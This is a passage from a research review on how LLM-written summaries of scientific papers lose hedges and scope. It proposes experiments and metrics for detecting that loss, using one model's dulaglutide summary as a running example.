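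Access limits this approach too. The training text for *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a small model for classifying and comparing text, includes papers from two scientific archives, but only those openly available for reuse. Publishers can license paywalled papers to developers, which would help with findings that otherwise reach the corpus only through an abstract or a news story. Developers who licensed these papers would still have to decide how often to repeat them in the training data.

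Retrieval is a third defence. If an AI search tool opens the original paper before answering, the model doesn't have to rely on summaries it saw in training. This is probably the strongest argument against alarm, especially for new findings, which may not have been in the training data. But the models in earlier sections often overstated text they had been given, and a habit learned in training could affect how they summarise a retrieved paper. The search may also return an AI-written page rather than the paper. Liu cites an experiment in which generated answers displaced human-written material in search rankings.

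### The experiment that is still missing

No study seems to have tested whether hedges dropped from summaries also disappear from the output of models trained on those summaries. The closest work examines the kinds of text models may learn from and the text they produce. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), for example, compared the frequency of expressions of confidence and doubt in news, research papers, online comments and books with their frequency in the output of five commercial models. Such a comparison can show that a model's writing resembles one genre more than another, but not which training pages caused the resemblance.

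Researchers could adapt Gaber and colleagues' method to test this directly:

1. Invent about 2,000 research findings, so that no model can already know them, and write a paper for each one with clear limits and hedges.
2. Have LLMs summarise the papers. Sort the summaries into those that kept the hedge and scope and those that lost one or both.
3. Assign the findings at random to groups. One group would have only the paper, another the paper and nine faithful summaries, and another the paper and nine summaries without the hedge. A further group would have the nine unhedged summaries but no paper.
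4. Mix the documents into ordinary training text and train a model from scratch. Within each comparison, the total number of exposures to a finding should be the same, so the group with only the paper would need extra copies of it.
5. Ask the finished model open questions about each finding, without giving it any documents. People who don't know which group a finding belongs to would then score the answers for scope and certainty.

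Gaber and colleagues placed 16 groups of 128 facts in a single training run, so they could test many mixtures with one model. The most useful comparison would be between nine faithful summaries and nine unhedged ones. If the model hedged less about the findings with unhedged summaries, the summaries must have caused the difference, since the rest of the training was the same.

That comparison would miss a general change in the model's tone, because the change would affect every group. To detect it, researchers would need to train a second model on the same text but with only faithful summaries, then compare how the two models describe findings that both saw only in the original paper. They could also give each model the original papers when it answers, to measure how much retrieval corrects any distortion.

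## Tests that could detect the loss of accuracy

The results of any study of distorted summaries depend on how researchers score the text. Many standard measures ignore scope because computer scientists designed them to compare wording or to find invented facts. These measures will detect little wrong with LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide.

### Common measures and the dulaglutide sentence

The oldest measures count shared words. The best known, ROUGE, usually compares a machine's summary with one written by a person, though researchers also use it to compare a summary with its source. The trial conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote has 43 words. LLaMA's sentence summarizing it has 18, and 11 of them (61%) also appear in the conclusion. If LLaMA had called the drug "an ineffective and unsafe treatment option", the score would still have been 61%. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via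 Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) gives this failure to measure meaning as a reason for using LLMs as judges instead.

BERTScore, a newer measure, uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a set of numbers, then matches it to the closest word in the other text. It can match "physician" with "doctor", but it is poor at detecting lost uncertainty. In the hospital records studied by Du and colleagues, BERTScore stayed between 82% and 86% in every test, while the share of conditions still in the summary that kept their original level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%. When the researchers told Claude to preserve uncertainty in its summaries for doctors, that share rose by 19 percentage points and BERTScore by 2.5.

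Belem and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar measure. They had two LLMs change a few words in scientific findings to make them sound more or less certain, and the edited findings still typically scored close to 1, the maximum, for similarity to the originals. They wanted high scores, as a sign that the edits had not changed the subject, but a test of summaries that relied on this measure would miss such changes in certainty.

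Entailment models test whether one text follows from another. "Bright light improved alertness in nurses" follows from "bright light improved alertness in nurses and porters", but not the other way round. Nor does "improves" follow from "may improve". A good entailment model should therefore catch many broadened or inflated claims, and it should reject LLaMA's sentence because the trial's conclusion doesn't establish that the drug is safe. But it can't detect omissions, since a summary that leaves out a side effect still follows from the source. It will also miss most added doubt, because "the treatment may have worked" follows from "the treatment worked".

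Other tools split a summary into separate claims and check each one. LLaMA's sentence might become "dulaglutide is effective for blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes" and "dulaglutide is safe for them". The trial's conclusion loosely supports the first claim but not the second, so the score would be one out of two, though a tool that split the sentence more finely might report four out of five. Either way, the result identifies "safe" as the unsupported word, which is more useful than a single score for the whole text. However, neither claim mentions the dose, the placebo or the 26 weeks, so a lenient checker would not detect that they are missing.

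The table shows how much depends on that one word. The first row is calculated, and the other rows show the result each measure should give if it works as intended.

| Measure | LLaMA's sentence | The sentence without "and safe" | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 61% | 69% | Nearly everything, even a reversed meaning |
| BERTScore | Fairly high | Fairly high | Changes in scope or certainty |
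| Entailment | Fail | Possibly a pass | Omissions and added doubt |
| Separate claims | 1 of 2 supported | 1 of 1 supported | Omissions and missing conditions |

Without "and safe", the sentence could pass all four tests even though it has lost most of the trial's conditions.

Automatic measures of a summary's accuracy don't always work as intended. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six of them, including an entailment model, three models trained to check facts, and GPT-4o mini with a simple prompt. They compared how much each score changed when a person corrected an error with how much it changed when GPT-4 only reworded the summary. For four of the six, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. A summary that wrongly called a drug safe might therefore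 score better if it also gave the number of participants.

GPT-4o mini was the hardest to fool, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. When the researchers deliberately altered facts in the sources, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2% with accurate sources but still a low rate. The dulaglutide sentence could be a harder case, because the source doesn't contradict the word "safe" and a model's training data may include the drug's approval by regulators.

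*FactPICO* (2024) comes closer to measuring what a doctor needs. Its raters separately score how well a summary of a medical trial describes the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). They also score how well it reports the result, and record any false additions. LLaMA's sentence would lose marks for the missing placebo comparison, and probably for the dose and the result for body-mass index (BMI). PICO has no category for time, so raters could overlook the 26 weeks. *FactPICO* found that simpler summaries tended to be less factual, though it tested only older models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca).

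### Scores for scope and certainty

Once they have classed each text as broad or restricted, Peters and Chin-Yee count in two ways. The net count is the number of broad summaries minus the number of broad sources. The case-by-case count compares each summary with its own source and records every change. The two are related by a simple formula:

net count = summaries that broadened − summaries that narrowed

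Subtraction lets opposite errors cancel out. These are the results for the four older models, which each summarised 200 abstracts in response to a plain request:

| Model | Broadened | Narrowed | Net | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 9 | 14 | 32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 | 8 | 33 | 49 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 43 | 17 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude 2 | 10 | 13 | −3 | 23 |

GPT-4 Turbo did worse than LLaMA 2 by the net count, but LLaMA 2 changed more summaries. (The published table gives Claude 2's net count as 0, although 105 broad summaries minus 108 broad abstracts is −3.) The net count is suitable for judging whether a large collection of summaries leans towards broad claims, but a reader deciding whether to trust a particular summary needs the case-by-case count.

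The measured rate of broadening also depends on the denominator. Because 108 of the 200 abstracts were already broad, summaries could broaden only the other 92. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41, which is 21% of all its summaries but 45% of those where broadening was possible.

The dulaglutide sentence counts as one overgeneralisation. It would still count as one if LLaMA had kept the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks but written "is superior", and adding or removing "safe" doesn't change the count. The score is therefore useful for finding a tendency across many summaries, but it can't show how serious any one change is.

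Belem and colleagues measure certainty instead. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for one pair of texts is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 15 sound less certain, certainty distortion is 45%.

Since nobody can measure c directly, the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the two texts blindly. It chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", and then repeats the comparison with the texts in reverse order. If the two answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

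To validate the judge, the researchers collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people. Each person rated 20 pairs, giving about 11 ratings per pair. The average person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the consensus of the others, and the judge's correlated at 0.47. But agreement among the raters was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person when averaging over hundreds of sentences, but a single sentence may have no settled answer. All the raters were English-speaking US adults with degrees, so the results may not reflect how other patients understand doubt.

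Comparing texts directly works better than scoring each one separately. An older classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1 to a finding worded with "suggested". Changing the verb to "strongly support" raised the score only to 0.999, because it was already close to the maximum. GPT-5.4 nano had a similar problem when it scored texts separately. When it compared them directly, it correctly identified 52 of 100 weakened findings and 69 of 100 strengthened ones. The larger GPT-5.4 mini, told to reason first, identified 99 of the weakened findings and 91 of the strengthened ones.

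This measure would probably show little or no change for the dulaglutide pair, because neither sentence contains a hedge. A summary can lose most of a finding's scope while keeping its certainty, so a good test has to measure both.

### Matching each doubt to its diagnosis

Du and colleagues pair each expression of certainty or doubt with the condition it describes. This catches a summary that moves "possible" from one diagnosis to another, which counting hedges across the whole text would miss. Suppose a record mentions "possible pneumonia" and "no evidence of a collapsed lung", and the summary says only that the patient has pneumonia. The summary has kept one of the two conditions, but has turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one.

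Scoring the two kinds of loss separately prevents a misleading result. A summary that repeated only the firm diagnoses would score 100% for certainty, but its low score for keeping conditions would show that it had left out the doubtful ones. Other scores record smaller shifts towards certainty and cases where a model added doubt.

The team found the pairs with fixed rules and a medical dictionary instead of an LLM, so that LLMs would not be tested on pairs an LLM had chosen. The two reviewers who checked a sample of the pairs agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.61). The boundaries between levels of certainty are less reliable, because the paper's main table lists "suspicious for" and "concerning for" as signs that a condition is probable, while its full list puts them under possible. Moving these phrases to the other level would change the scores for exact matches but not the count of doubts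 deleted altogether.

### Coverage, depth and warrant

Spitale and Germani, who call source support "warrant", propose measuring how easily a reader can trace a summary's claims to the evidence. Coverage is the proportion of claims that link to a source. Depth is the effort needed to get from a claim to its evidence, so a link to the relevant passage is better than a link to a 40-page report.

Suppose a summary makes ten claims and links eight of them to sources, and six of those sources support their claims. Coverage (the share of claims with links) is 80% and warrant (the share of linked sources that support their claims) is 75%, so a reader could confirm six of the ten claims. If three of those six links lead to the first page of a long report, many readers will confirm only the other three. Depth, the effort it takes to find the support within a source, has no agreed unit, but researchers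 could measure it by timing readers or counting the words they have to read.

An AI tool could report all three without knowing who will read the summary or why. Existing tests measure something close to warrant, but Spitale and Germani found that these tests largely leave out the other two.

A summary can do well on these measures by linking every claim to the right passage, yet still leave out a serious side effect. The measures also score summaries one at a time, which Spitale and Germani criticise in other tests. Good links can help later readers only if whoever copies the text into a guideline or leaflet keeps them, so a test should check the copy as well as the original summary.

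### Models as judges

Having people score thousands of summaries is expensive, so researchers often use an LLM instead. An LLM that makes the same mistake as the summariser, such as treating "is effective" as a fair paraphrase of "was superior to placebo", will not catch it.

The choice of judge can also change the size of the result. When Yun and colleagues measured how much spin survived in plain-language summaries, they got the lowest figure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and the highest, nearly twice as large, with OpenBioLLM 70B. The result depended far more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them. All three judges found that spin survived, so that finding is more reliable than any estimate of how much survived.

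The same study tested whether models could detect spin when asked. The 22 models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and some gave the same answer for every abstract. Spin swayed even the models that detected it best, so passing such a test doesn't show that a model will judge anything else impartially.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) used a model less directly, asking OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. They showed it only the abstract's conclusions and then, in a separate round, the title and full abstract. Accuracy was 92% with the conclusions and 97% with the full abstract. In ten trials, the model wrongly inferred success from the conclusions but recognised the failure from the full abstract.

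Eight of those ten had a questionable conclusion. Six did not mention the main outcome, one highlighted an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed the main outcome with secondary ones. The other two were false alarms. Their conclusions clearly named the better treatment, but the model did not identify it as the one used for comparison.

This is promising, but the study did not measure how much spin the method missed. The researchers also examined ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusions alone, and one of them reported only a favourable subgroup. If one in ten of the remaining 90 or so trials in this group had the same fault, the method would have missed about as many cases as it found. A sample of ten is far too small to establish that rate, but the missed case shows why people should check some of the texts that a judge passes as well as those it flags. The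 same method could work for summaries, by asking a model the same questions about the summary and the source and checking whether the answers differ.

The order of the texts also affects AI judges' answers. When Belem and colleagues reversed the two texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave conflicting answers for 7% to 13% of paraphrases and 10% to 18% of news-style rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them. It tended to examine the second text more closely. They then used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to resolve the conflicts. It rated half of them as ties and gave no consistent answer for another third. A study that ran each comparison in only one order could have counted many of these pairs as real changes in certainty.

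Splitting the question of faithfulness into specific criteria can make LLMs' judgments more accurate. Sheth and colleagues had LLMs rate texts against a list of such criteria, then trained a small program to decide from the ratings whether each text was faithful. With the model Qwen3-235B, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful texts) rose from 77% to 82% on one set of tests in several languages and from 70% to 75% on another. Neither set focused on scientific findings, and a judge with 80% accuracy still gets one text in five wrong.

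### A fuller test

A better test would fill in a form for every finding instead of giving each summary one score. For the dulaglutide pair, it might look like this:

| Item | Trial's conclusion | LLaMA's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg a week | Missing |
| Comparison | Placebo | Missing |
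| Period | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Results | Better blood sugar control, no effect on BMI | Better blood sugar control, "safe" |
| Certainty | Plain statement | Plain statement |
| Recommendation | None | Hinted at by "treatment option" |
| Source | The trial | No link |

The researchers should decide in advance which items matter for at least two uses, such as choosing papers to read and choosing a treatment. If a summary passed for the first use but failed for the second, they would detect the danger Spitale and Germani describe before anyone misused the summary.

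Press officers, journalists and medical experts should summarise the same papers as the models, with the same instructions and word limit. The raters shouldn't know who wrote each summary. Some of the papers should be newer than the models' training data, so that a model can't draw on other people's accounts of them.

The test should then follow each summary through several rewrites, perhaps into a news item, then a web page, then a chatbot's answer. Different models should write the successive versions, and raters should compare each version with both the original paper and the previous version. In half of the chains of rewrites, the models should also have access to the paper. The difference between the two halves would show how much checking the source helps.

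Finally, readers should answer questions about a text, because their ratings of it can be misleading. *ReLay* cites earlier work in which readers understood human-written summaries better than LLM-written ones, though they rated both similarly. In its own study, 50 laypeople read three expert summaries and later three that GPT-5.2 had tailored to questions they had asked a chatbot. They understood the tailored summaries better. But everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped, and discussing a paper with a chatbot could itself improve understanding.

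*ReLay*'s medical reviewers chose questions about each study's purpose and results and left out details of method. That is sensible for checking whether people grasp the main point, but a test of lost scope would have to cover some of those details. After reading about dulaglutide, for example, people could be asked what the researchers compared it with, how long the trial lasted, and whether the result applies to a 50-year-old. The first two questions could include "the text doesn't say" as a choice, and a reader of LLaMA's sentence who picked it for both would at least know what was missing.

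### How many summaries a test needs

Suppose researchers expect 20% of human summaries to overgeneralise and want to be able to detect a rate of 30% in AI summaries. They choose the usual 5% significance level, allowing for a difference in either direction, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of summaries in each group:

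n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.30, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 summaries per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 per group, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number.

An unreliable judge also increases the number of summaries needed. If a judge is right about 80% of both good and bad summaries, true error rates of 20% and 30% will appear as 32% and 38%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, so each group needs about 990 summaries instead of 290. Paying people to score 290 summaries carefully could be a better use of money than having a model score hundreds more.

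A paired design, in which a person and a model summarise the same papers, usually needs fewer. Some papers are easy to overgeneralise and others are hard, and pairing removes that source of variation from the comparison. Imagine these results for 100 papers:

| | AI summary overgeneralises | AI summary does not |
|---|---|---|
| Human summary overgeneralises | 15 | 5 |
| Human summary does not | 15 | 65 |

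The error rates are again 20% and 30%, but only the 20 papers on which just one of the two summaries has an error help to show which writer does worse. With this much overlap, the test needs about 155 papers by the standard calculation for paired results, or 310 summaries instead of 580. If the AI were no more likely to make an error on papers where the human did, pairing would not reduce the number of summaries needed.

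Errors in the same summary tend to occur together, so a study of 300 findings from 60 papers gives less information than one of 300 findings from 300 papers. Peters and Chin-Yee allowed for a similar problem in their regressions by treating all the summaries of one abstract as related.

### Following claims onto the web and into models

Real web pages are harder to study than a planned chain of rewrites because researchers don't know which text each writer used. They could make this easier by choosing findings before publication. They would record the exact wording of the paper, abstract and press release on the day each appeared, then search for the finding every week and save every page that reported it. The date of each saved copy would rule out some possible sources, since a page can't have drawn on text that didn't yet exist.

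Links would show some of the remaining connections, and distinctive wording could suggest others. Bixonimania was easy to follow because of its strange name, but researchers shouldn't release false medical claims just to trace them. They could track accurate phrases instead. If the press release said "half a year" and the abstract said "26 weeks", a page that said "half a year" probably drew on the press release or a copy of it. Researchers would lose track of a claim once a model reworded the phrase, and two writers could choose the same words independently.

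Researchers would have to collect AI answers themselves, for example by asking several chatbots the same questions each month, with web search on and off, and saving each answer with the model's name and the date. If an overstatement appeared only when search was on, the retrieved pages would be the likely source. If it appeared with search off, the model might have learned it in training or produced it while writing the answer.

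To separate those last two explanations, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the altered text, as in the proposed experiment with invented findings. If both models answer questions about the same findings, the comparison is paired, and the sample-size calculation above applies. But because chance affects training, two models trained on identical text can give different answers. Researchers would therefore need to train several models with the altered text and several without it, which is affordable only with fairly small models.

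A cheaper study could compare commercial models from before and after a finding spread online. The newer model will differ in many other ways, so the researchers would also need a comparison group of findings whose limitations were included in web coverage. Suppose the rate of overstatement rose by 12 percentage points for findings with distorted coverage and by 4 points for the others. The extra 8 points would be evidence that the coverage had affected the model, but not proof, because findings that attract exaggerated coverage may also be easier for a model to exaggerate without it.
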